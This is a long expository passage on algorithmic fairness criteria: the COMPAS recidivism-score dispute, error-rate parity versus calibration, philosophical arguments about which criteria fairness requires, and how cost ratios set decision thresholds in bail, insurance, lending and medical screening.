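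Both sides considered the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants. They agreed that false accusations mattered but divided them by different totals. The harm table for a bail hearing could not have settled their argument, because it would have listed the same harm for both sides.

Which group had the higher rate of missed cases also depends on the measure. Among defendants who were later rearrested, a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants had received low scores. But Black defendants with low scores were more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with low scores, by 6 percentage points. Northpointe's defence is therefore stronger for high scores than for low ones.

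#### How much the base rates explain

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says that its analysis did account for base rates. The regression adjusted for later arrests as well as criminal history, age and gender, and Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. Northpointe had also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, it found a larger disparity, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

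In one of its answers, however, ProPublica wrongly infers from the likelihood ratio that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own counts, 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 59 percent of white defendants. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by FPR, is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It measures how much a higher score raises the odds of rearrest, and those odds were already higher for Black defendants.

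Chouldechova describes the unequal error rates as a direct consequence of predictive parity and different base rates, but the identity supports this only in part. The FPR for Black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants. Different base rates alone would make the ratio 1.63. The tool's somewhat better precision for Black defendants lowers the ratio to 1.39, and its higher recall for them, 72 against 52 percent, raises it to 1.91. Some imbalance was unavoidable, but its size also depended on where the scores fell relative to the cutoff.

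Differences in criminal record do not explain the whole gap either. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

She also shows how such a gap could affect sentencing. Suppose judges gave the maximum sentence to everyone with a higher-risk score and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups would differ by the gap in FPR times the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With a gap of 21 points and a 12-month difference, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average, even if precision were equal across groups.

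None of these figures measures reoffending. Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group than from another, every rate in the table may be misleading.

#### How easily the denominators get mixed up

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, suggests that equal FPR seems important partly because it sounds like calibration. Both can be described as wrongly labelling people high risk at equal rates, so they are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, explains the COMPAS dispute by defining the FPR as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is the FDR. Anyone who applied that definition to the counts would get 37 and 41 percent and conclude that ProPublica had the disparity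 backwards.

### Is either kind of equality a requirement of fairness?

The impossibility results pose a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both kinds of equality. Several philosophers and legal scholars deny that it does, though they disagree about which kind to drop.

#### Hellman's case for error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what people should believe, while error rates concern what they should do. If a high score implies the same risk for Black and white defendants, a judge knows how confident to be that a particular defendant will reoffend. Fairness is usually about how people treat each other, so Hellman considers predictive parity a poor measure of it.

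This distinction is too sharp, because judges act on their beliefs. In Long's example, a score of 8 implies an 80 percent risk of rearrest for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with an 8 exposes Black defendants at that score to a 40 percent chance of needless detention, compared with 20 percent for white defendants. This has the same effect as openly using a stricter rule for Black defendants.

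Hellman also makes a more modest and more convincing claim, that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself. It is grounds for suspicion because the data may reflect earlier bias, or the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice. COMPAS wrongly flagged 1.5 Black defendants for each one it missed, but 0.76 white defendants for each one it missed, as if false alarms mattered less for Black defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King also treat such a difference as initial evidence of unfairness, because it suggests that the people using the tool do not care equally about both groups.

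Hellman describes this comparison in one place as a ratio of errors and in another as a ratio of error rates, and the two can give different results. In the example with groups A and B, the classifier with equal precision makes one false positive for every two false negatives in both groups, but the ratio of FPR to FNR is 0.33 in group A and 0.13 in group B. An auditor would therefore suspect the classifier only if they compared the ratios of error rates.

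Hellman finds greater accuracy the most promising remedy, including accuracy gained by letting an algorithm use race to decide which other facts are informative. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending among white people but not among Black people. Hellman argues that US law permits this use of race more often than developers assume.

#### Long's case against equal FPR

Long argues that equal FPR has nothing to do with fairness in itself. In his main example, a teacher grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. The teacher's B grades are correct 80 percent of the time in both discussion sections.

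| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get a B as A students in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way there. Long argues more generally that someone who has no reason to prefer being in another group has no complaint of procedural unfairness on that ground, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the procedure is not unfair to the group.

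The argument is sound about Filbert, but it depends on why the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher misgraded one A paper in ten at random, the FPR would be 10 percent in both sections. If it is 40 percent in section 2 under the same standards, the A papers there must look more like B papers. This may be chance in a classroom, but an insurer might find honest claimants from one district suspicious because it has investigated that district more often in the past. No single claimant would fare better by moving house if the record moved too, but honest people in the district would still have grounds to object to the use of such records. A high FPR might alert an auditor to the problem.

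Long partly accepts this. He allows that unequal FPRs can be a symptom of miscalibration or of underlying inequality, that needless detentions may do more damage where they are common, and that other people may draw harmful conclusions from a high rate. Like Hellman, he treats a gap in FPRs as a reason to investigate further, but they disagree about whether equalising the rates is worthwhile for its own sake.

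Long's strongest reason for saying no is a variation on COMPAS which shows that equalising error rates can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose officials give money to people with a high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. The FPR is still higher for Black defendants, so equalising it would mean giving the money to fewer Black people, or to more white people at lower risk. Under the guides' rule for assistive actions, officials would compare the FNR instead. But the tool misses 48 percent of the white defendants who are later rearrested and 28 percent of the Black ones, so equalising the FNR would also shift money towards white defendants.

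He also explains why equal FPR seems right to so many people. Suppose a caving trip is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall, and the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them a 20 percent chance of exclusion, so the exclusion rate among short people would be equal for men and women. But organisers who can only guess height from stride length do not know who the short people are. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are equally likely to be too tall.

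#### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion that fairness requires. Hertweck (2023) explains his argument in *People are not coins*. Each person gets a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50 percent. The algorithm uses all the relevant evidence and treats everyone alike, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair, but it can still violate most of the common criteria.

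Suppose 50 people in one room have coins that land heads 90 percent of the time, and the other 50 have coins that land heads 10 percent of the time. In a second room, the chances are 60 percent for 50 people and 40 percent for the other 50. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. In the first room, the algorithm predicts heads for 50 people and is wrong for 5 of them, which gives an FPR of 10 percent and an FDR of 10 percent. In the second room, it is wrong for 20 of 50, so both rates are 40 percent. Calibration holds in both rooms because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

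Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept the argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times. A classifier has no such record for a defendant or an insurance customer, so it predicts what they will do from what other people have done. Whether that is fair to them depends on which people the classifier treats as similar, a question that does not arise in Hedden's case.

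This reply limits how far the coin case applies, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates. Hertweck acknowledges this, concluding only that the criteria could still be necessary for some systems. Equal precision fails in the two rooms just as equal FPR does, so Hedden's argument supports calibrated scores but not predictive parity after a threshold.

#### Whether fairness requires calibration

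Calibration has its own critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by Hu that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups, such as Black and white people, but not for every group a person belongs to, unless it is perfectly accurate. The same score can therefore mean different things depending on someone's group. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. A judge who relied on calibration by race would still overestimate the danger from women.

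Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that the answer depends on the application. They start from a philosophical definition under which a practice is discriminatory only if, among other conditions, it treats members of a socially important group worse than others because they belong to it. They then compare two cases. In the first, a recommendation system gives people scores that are not calibrated between groups, and one group is worse off in expectation as a result. In the second, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores, but the FPR and FNR are each equal across groups and no group is worse off.

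Loi and Heitz's conclusion weakens every argument from a single example, including Filbert and the coins, because a case in which calibration matters shows only that it can matter. They also disagree with Hellman's view that calibration concerns only belief, since the scores make the people in their first case worse off.

### Choosing a family in practice

The choice between separation and sufficiency should start with how people use the output. If staff combine a score with other evidence, they need to know what risk it implies, so calibration within groups is essential. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that such uses may involve no fixed threshold or formal decision process. Calibration does not depend on any later decision, but the FPR and FNR have no definite values until someone fixes which scores count as a flag.

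If a system acts automatically on a threshold, the person affected sees the decision but not the score. An honest claimant whose payment stops gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally reliable for men and women. Separation better addresses the complaint of being wrongly flagged, provided the organisation trusts its labels. The case for separation is even stronger when earlier mistreatment may have made innocent members of one group look suspicious.

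Equal precision is harder to defend as an aim in itself. Long and Hedden argue for calibrated scores, which can produce unequal precision even when people with the same score are treated the same. The main philosophical arguments for sufficiency therefore do not support the Compass's rule, which leads from precision to predictive parity when the output is a label. A large gap in precision is still worth investigating, because it may come from a miscalibrated score.

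#### Which rates an organisation can observe

The choice also depends on which outcomes the organisation learns. An insurer that investigates only flagged claims knows the FDR but none of the other three rates. If courts release every defendant with a low score before trial and detain the rest, they can calculate the FOR from rearrests among those released. They cannot calculate the FDR, because they don't know how many of the detained defendants would have been rearrested. COMPAS was easier to study because courts did not follow the score mechanically.

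The way a dataset is built also matters. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building its dataset, which therefore contained too large a share of people who reoffended. Correcting the error lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It hardly changes the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated only among people with the same label. If those two rates stay the same, the tool's overall precision falls from 61 to about 52 percent. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the figures Northpointe relied on.

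Developers often create the same distortion deliberately by testing a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Suppose an insurer tests on 500 frauds and 500 honest claims, and finds a recall of 60 percent and an FPR of 5 percent. Precision on this test is 92 percent. If only 2 percent of real claims are fraudulent, precision in use will be about 20 percent. The insurer can use the test to compare the FPR and FNR of men and women, but the test's precision figures are poor estimates of the precision investigators will see.

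By contrast, a sample that contains too many flagged people can still give a correct FDR and FOR, because each rate covers only people who received the same decision. The FPR and FNR will be wrong unless someone adjusts for the sampling.

When positive cases are rare, the false positive share approximates the FPR and can be calculated without knowing the outcomes of unflagged cases. An insurer that investigates every flagged claim knows how many honest customers it flagged and how many customers filed claims. If fewer than 5 percent of claims are fraudulent, the FPR exceeds the false positive share by at most about 5 percent of that share. The insurer can then compare honest men's and honest women's risk of being investigated without investigating any unflagged claims. The approximation fails for COMPAS, where 39 and 51 percent of defendants in the two groups were rearrested.

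#### Using the identity as a benchmark

An organisation that has chosen a family of criteria does not need exact equality between groups. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose keeping differences in the FNR within a small tolerance while minimising the weighted cost of all errors. They argue that this makes acceptable solutions easier to find and can improve accuracy. To set the weights, the organisation must state how bad it thinks each kind of error is. Closing the remaining gap may require group-specific thresholds, which have drawbacks and legal risks.

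Before accepting a gap in FPR as a consequence of equal precision, an organisation can calculate how large a gap the base rates would produce. If precision and recall are equal across two groups, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their values of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. For COMPAS, the expected ratio is 1.63 and the observed ratio is 1.91. For the fictional insurer, the base rates are equal, so the expected ratio is 1, but the FPR for women is twice that for men.

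The insurer's classifier is worse at judging women's claims by every measure in the grid, so the insurer cannot give honest women the answer Northpointe gave ProPublica. It should look for better information about women's claims before trading off one family of criteria against the other.

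## Putting numbers on the costs

An organisation has to decide how many false positives it will accept to avoid a false negative and, separately, how the errors should fall on different groups. Most of the published guides conflate these decisions by recommending making the more harmful error equally common in every group. For example, the fictional insurer could satisfy predictive equality by wrongly flagging six more honest men, even if it considers false accusations the worse error.

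An organisation can answer the first question by putting a cost on each error. To answer the second, it must also decide whether an error has the same cost in every group, and whether it objects to inequality in itself.

### From costs to a decision threshold

Suppose the insurer has a calibrated score *s* for each claim. A false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a claim is a mistake with probability 1 − *s*, so its expected cost is (1 − *s*) × c_FP. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of *s* × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

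*s* > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Of every four claims with a score of 0.75, three are fraudulent. Flagging all four produces one false positive, against an honest claimant, at a cost of 3. Clearing all four misses three frauds at a cost of 1 each, so the two choices are equally bad. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so the insurer can measure them in any unit.

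If correct decisions also have costs and benefits, c_FP and c_FN measure how much worse each wrong decision is than the correct one. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that designers should start from such consequences rather than from a formal criterion. Their main example is screening for diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, a missed patient loses 49 times that cost, because the patient would also have had to take the test. The threshold is 1/(1 + 49), so doctors should screen anyone whose risk is above 2 percent.

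The formula works only if the score is calibrated within each group. The same paper describes a diabetes model that uses age and body mass index (BMI) but not race. At the same age and BMI, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans, so the model underestimates their risk. A doctor who screened patients with scores above 1.5 percent would be screening white patients at an actual risk of 1 percent and Asian patients at an actual risk of 3 percent.

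### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Even a perfectly calibrated score with a single threshold usually produces different error rates across groups, as in Hedden's coin example. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and 280 in each group commit fraud. The scores are calibrated in both groups but distributed differently.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 fraudulent, 40 honest | 80 fraudulent, 20 honest |
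| 0.6 | none | 30 fraudulent, 20 honest |
| 0.2 | none | 170 fraudulent, 680 honest |
| 0.15 | 120 fraudulent, 680 honest | none |

With a threshold of 0.75, the insurer flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. The FPR is 5.6 percent in group A (40/720) and 2.8 percent in group B (20/720). Honest members of group A are twice as likely to face an investigation, although the base rates are equal and the insurer applies the same threshold to everyone. The rates differ because more members of group A have high scores.

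Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The threshold determines how the insurer treats people at the margin, whose scores are close to 0.75, but an error rate also depends on people whose scores are further away. The 2023 paper proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, no cost-minimising rule gives groups equal selection rates or equal FPRs. It illustrates this with survey data on about 15,000 adults in the United States. A threshold of 1.5 percent would send 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans for diabetes screening. The FPRs, which are the screening rates among people without diabetes, would be 79 and 67 percent. They are high because a test does little harm compared with a missed case, so the threshold is set low.

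#### What two thresholds imply

The insurer could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for group B to 0.6. It would then flag 50 more people in that group, 20 of them honest, and both rates would be 5.6 percent.

Any threshold *t* implies a cost ratio, because c_FP/c_FN = *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.75, a false positive counts as much as 3 false negatives, and at 0.6 it counts as much as 1.5. By using these thresholds, the insurer would be treating a needless investigation as half as bad when it happens to a member of group B. Few organisations that adopt predictive equality would want to defend that.

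Different thresholds are defensible if the harms differ. An investigation that delays a payment by a month may do more damage to people without savings, and if one group has a higher concentration of such people, it should have a higher threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, generally favour a single threshold but accept that it does not suit every case. For example, a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups, and a university might admit a more diverse class because all its students benefit. People can examine and dispute these claims about costs and benefits.

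### The bail study

In a 2017 study of pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much requiring equal rates across racial groups would reduce public safety. They counted the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracted a fixed cost *c* for every person detained. The best rule under this measure detains everyone whose risk is at least *c*. If the court must also equalise detention rates or FPRs, the best rule still uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group.

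The proof for equal FPRs relies on a swap. Suppose a court releases some high-risk defendants in a group while detaining others at lower risk. If it swaps them, it detains fewer people who would not have committed a violent crime, because such people are more common among lower-risk defendants. The group's FPR falls, so the court can detain more high-risk defendants until the FPR returns to its earlier level, which prevents more crime at the same FPR. The court can always make such a swap unless it already uses a threshold rule for the group.

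The researchers applied this to 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward County data that ProPublica compiled. They trained their own model, which did not use race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They chose thresholds that would detain 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

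| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the defendant would go free under a single threshold. The increases are also relative to that single-threshold rule, which would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would still detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

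These figures depend on the strong assumptions that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention has the same cost for every defendant. They also leave out long-term effects, which is why the researchers call their measure "immediate utility".

The study also warns against treating a single threshold as proof of fairness. Suppose 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. An official who wants to favor white defendants can ignore their records and give each a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, yet the court releases all the white defendants and detains the Black defendants whose records indicate a 40 percent risk.

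#### Later arguments about the study

Corbett-Davies and Goel, who both worked on the bail study, soon gave more weight to the problem of bad labels. They recommend predicting violent offences, because they expect less racial bias in arrests for those than in arrests for minor crimes. The bail study had already done this, but predicting violent offences reduces the problem without removing it.

Other researchers attribute the conflict between fairness and performance to biased labels. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites two papers from 2019 and 2020 that take this view, and others that attribute the conflict to real differences between groups. If the labels exaggerate the risk in one group, some of the "high-risk" defendants whom an equal-rates rule releases are not high risk, and the measured loss of safety overstates the real loss. Wu and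 colleagues summarise an analysis of COMPAS by Lagioia and co-authors, which concludes that separate thresholds reduce accuracy when scores are equally reliable in each group, but may correct predictions based on biased records.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* expands the original argument about public safety into a broader case against formal criteria. It simulates a college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. For each of five causal criteria, such as counterfactual fairness, every policy that satisfied it was worse than some other policy on both academic preparation and diversity. Because the criteria were causal, the simulation does not bear directly on equal FPR or FNR. The paper also mentions a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

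### Levelling down and the minimax alternative

When the insurer lowered the threshold for group B, it achieved equality by investigating more honest people in that group, without making anyone in group A better off. Philosophers raise the levelling-down objection to equality in such cases, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing.

Screening equal shares of two groups for diabetes can hurt both. To screen 75 percent of each, doctors would have to raise the risk threshold for testing to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would have one they do not need. These thresholds imply that early treatment is worth 100 tests to a white patient but only about 45 to an Asian American patient.

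Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, propose making the highest group error rate as low as possible instead of making all the rates equal. They have in mind systems such as those that predict which children are at risk of harm, where nearly all the families judged may be disadvantaged. Raising one group's error rate to match another's would then harm people who are already badly off.

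The minimax rule chooses the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. No group does worse under this rule than under equal error rates. Suppose the best model with equal rates makes errors on 20 percent of each group. That model is also a candidate under the minimax rule, so no group's error rate under the minimax model can exceed 20 percent, and some may be lower.

In each round, their algorithm trains a model and then gives more weight to groups with high error rates for the next round. The final classifier chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. This method can handle overlapping groups, such as women and older people, and the classifier does not need to know a person's group. The algorithm's guarantee for new cases is limited by the data on the smallest group.

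The minimax rule does not work for the FPR alone, because a classifier that flags nobody has an FPR of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore cap each group's FPR and minimise the overall error within that limit. The next table uses the same approach for groups A and B, but minimises total cost instead of overall error, counting each false positive as 3 and each false negative as 1.

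| Rule | FPR, A | FPR, B | Frauds missed, A | Frauds missed, B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.75 for everyone | 5.6% | 2.8% | 120 | 200 | 500 |
| Threshold of 0.6 for group B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 120 | 170 | 530 |
| Clear half of A's flagged claims at random | 2.8% | 2.8% | 200 | 200 | 520 |
| Cap each group's FPR at 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 160 | 200 | 510 |

The second and third rules both satisfy predictive equality, but one investigates 20 more honest people in group B, while the other investigates 20 fewer in group A. Predictive equality treats these outcomes as equally fair, so it leaves out a difference the insurer should care about. A cap never gives the insurer a reason to lower group B's threshold, because group B is already below the cap.

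With a cap of 4.2 percent, the insurer spares 10 honest members of group A but misses 40 more frauds. With a cap below 2.8 percent, it would also have to release some flagged claims in group B. Someone has to set the cap, and the minimax principle is no help in choosing it when the concern is a single type of error.

### Criteria based on harm to the person judged

An organisation can also compare the harms themselves. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) give each combination of decision and label a utility, which is positive if the person judged benefits and negative if they are harmed. They then compare each group's average utility, either for all members or only for those with a relevant claim, such as honest claimants.

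The familiar criteria are special cases of this method. Suppose an honest claimant has a utility of −1 if investigated and 0 if not. The average utility of honest women is then minus their FPR, so equal average utility for honest men and women is the same as equal FPR. Other choices give the other criteria:

| Criterion | Utility depends on | People compared |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | whether the person is selected | everyone |
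| Equal FPR | whether the person is selected | people who should not be selected |
| Equal FNR | whether the person is selected | people who should be selected |
| Equal FDR | whether the selection is correct | people selected |

The size of the harm does not affect these comparisons. If an investigation has a utility of −100 instead of −1, both averages are multiplied by 100, so they are equal only if they were equal before. An organisation that equalises FPRs therefore does not have to specify how bad a false positive is, but it assumes that a false positive is equally bad in each group.

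That assumption can be false. The insurer's FPR is 21 percent for men and 43 percent for women. If its investigations lasted twice as long for men and did twice the harm, honest men and women would suffer about the same average harm despite the unequal rates. If they instead lasted twice as long for women and did twice the harm, the average harm to honest women would be about four times as great as the average harm to honest men. An insurer can find out how long its investigations last.

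#### When a positive decision can hurt

The utilities matter more when the same decision helps some people and harms others. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but has severe side effects in some patients. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life over the next year. A treated patient loses 0.8 years with side effects and nothing without them. A patient with a 70 percent chance of avoiding side effects can expect to lose 0.24 years if treated, which is less than the 0.4 years lost without treatment. A patient with a 30 percent chance can expect to lose 0.56 years if treated and should decline the drug.

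The hospital treats patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50 percent. Fewer minority patients qualify, because side effects are more common among them. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug is likely to hurt, refuse majority patients whom it is likely to help, or both. Equal treatment rates would look fair only if one assumed that treatment is good for everyone.

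For this case, Baumann and colleagues instead choose the maximin rule, under which the hospital makes the worse-off group as well off as it can. A hospital can also use the framework to give extra weight to the worse-off group without ignoring the other, or to require a minimum average utility for every group.

The conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.8. If side effects took away 0.5 years instead, a patient with a 30 percent chance of avoiding them would lose 0.35 years with treatment and 0.4 without it. Minority patients with that chance would then benefit from the drug, and equal treatment rates could help them.

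### What the best compromises look like

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) use these utilities to study every compromise between the decision-maker's interests and fairness. The best compromises form the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot be improved on one count without getting worse on the other. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each group's probabilities, whatever the system's technical design. This extends the bail study's theorem to partial equality and to other principles, such as maximin.

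Surprisingly, the threshold may be an upper limit, so the rule selects the people with the *lowest* probabilities. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. In a simulated example, the decision-maker gains 1 from a correct selection and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, so the best threshold without any fairness requirement is 0.33. The person selected gains 1 from a correct selection and loses 1 from a wrong one, so selection benefits only people with a probability above 0.5.

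As the permitted gap between the groups shrinks, the best rule eventually selects everyone in one group and only people above 0.42 in the other. If the gap has to shrink further, the rule begins to exclude the first group's best candidates. This is levelling down, because the rule lowers the better-off group's average, with the least loss to the decision-maker, by selecting people whom the decision will probably hurt and refusing those it would help most. An organisation that tells an optimiser to minimise the gap should therefore check how the gap closed.

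Removing group membership from the data does not prevent separate thresholds. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing fairness algorithm on US census data, using it to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The algorithm had no access to the protected attribute, but as its selection rates became more equal, its decisions came to resemble those made with a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other. This was a single case, but it suggests that a court that forbids explicit group thresholds may have to decide what to do about a model that learns them from other data.

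Auditors can also use the frontier as a benchmark. They can estimate it from the distribution of probabilities in each group, without rebuilding the system, and check whether a company could have achieved the same performance with less inequality. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds or to full sufficiency, which each require two equalities.

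### Costs that appear after the decision

All these calculations treat the population as fixed, but decisions change it. For example, a borrower becomes a better credit risk after repaying a loan and a worse one after defaulting. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer lending policy that looks worse for the lender on past data can be better once those changes have happened.

Their theorem gives conditions under which it can. Consider an applicant from the disadvantaged group at the lender's break-even point, where a loan neither makes nor loses money on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Accepting such applicants can therefore leave the lender better off in the next round. Suppose fairness is judged only by how the worse-off group fares, a Rawlsian measure named after the philosopher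 John Rawls. Then for any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some policy that gives it more weight is at least as fair and at least as good for the lender, and strictly better in one of these respects.

The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using credit score data on Black and white Americans. They assumed that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns and lowers the applicant's score by 150 points, while a rejection lowers it by 50. The weight on fairness could range from 0 to 1.

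| Points gained by repaying | Weights on fairness that are too low for both sides | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest adequate weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would set the threshold for Black applicants at about 655. In all three cases the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When fairness was instead measured by the gap between the groups, with a gain of 75 points for repaying, the policy also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. The lender lost more on the white majority than it gained on Black applicants, so its own losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

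The paper also shows that accuracy can be misleading. In another simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. Lending to more Black applicants made the group less creditworthy on average, but the lender's accuracy improved because more of the applicants it later refused would have defaulted. The improvement disappeared when performance was measured only by the profits and losses on loans.

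These results show that a conflict between fairness and performance on past data can disappear over time, but not how often this happens in real lending, because the researchers chose the changes in scores instead of measuring them and followed applicants for only one further round. A lender with records of returning customers could estimate those changes.

### How far the numbers are arbitrary

The ratio between the two costs is the hardest number to justify. Wu and colleagues suggest that refusing credit to someone who deserves it does more than ten times as much harm as granting it to someone who cannot repay. On that view, a bank should lend to anyone with more than about a 9 percent chance of repaying. With the costs that Valdrighi and colleagues assume for the lender, the chance has to be above 83 percent. The first ratio is based on harm to society and the second on the lender's financial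 losses, and no formula can determine which losses to include.

An organisation may not need an exact ratio, though. For groups A and B, any ratio between 1.5 and 4 leads to the same decisions, because no claim has a score between 0.6 and 0.8. People who disagree about whether a false accusation is twice or three times as bad as a missed fraud would therefore flag the same claims. The insurer would also flag the 50 claims in group B with a score of 0.6 if the ratio were below 1.5, and would flag no claims if it were above 4. Real scores are less neatly spaced, but an organisation can still calculate how many decisions in each group change across the range of ratios that people find reasonable.

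A ratio is also easier to judge in terms of cases. Most people don't know whether a needless investigation is "three times as bad" as a missed fraud, but they can say whether they would investigate four customers knowing that three are committing fraud and one is honest. If they would refuse, their ratio is above 3, and the threshold should be above 0.75.

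## The choice in lending and in medical screening

Banks and screening programmes both offer something that people may need, so under the rule for assistive actions, both would compare false negative rates (FNR) across groups. For a bank, the FNR is the share of good borrowers it refuses. For a screening programme, it is the share of ill people it misses. The rule fits screening better than lending, because a needless check-up usually does a healthy person little harm, while a loan can ruin someone who cannot repay it.

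### What each mistake costs the bank and the borrower

A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the interest, and the borrower goes without whatever the loan would have paid for. A bank that lends to someone who defaults may lose part of the money, and the borrower ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow again. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann argue in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) that a default can hurt a customer more than a refusal.

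The bank's loss from a default depends on how much of the money it recovers. Kozodoi and his co-authors assume that 55 percent of defaulters eventually repay everything, 10 percent repay nothing, and the rest repay shares spread evenly in between. The average loss is then 27.5 cents per euro lent, slightly more than the 26.6 cents that a good loan earns. Other researchers assume much higher ratios of the loss on a default to the gain on a good loan. The threshold formula converts each ratio into the lowest chance of repayment at which the bank should lend.

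| Assumption | Loss from a default, relative to the profit on a good loan | Lend if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues | 1.03 | 51% |
| Hardt and colleagues | 4.6 | 82% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | 5 | 83% |

These ratios omit the harm to applicants. Valdrighi and his co-authors derive a separate break-even point for the borrower, based on changes in credit score. If repaying adds *b* points, defaulting subtracts *d* points and a refusal changes nothing, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above *d*/(*b* + *d*). With a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, the break-even chance is 150/225, or 67 percent.

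A lender with a break-even point of 83 percent would therefore refuse people with a 67 to 83 percent chance of repaying, even though a loan would help them on average. It could lend to more members of a disadvantaged group within that range without lowering their average score. If repaying added only 37.5 points, the borrower's break-even point would rise to 80 percent, leaving a range of only 80 to 83 percent.

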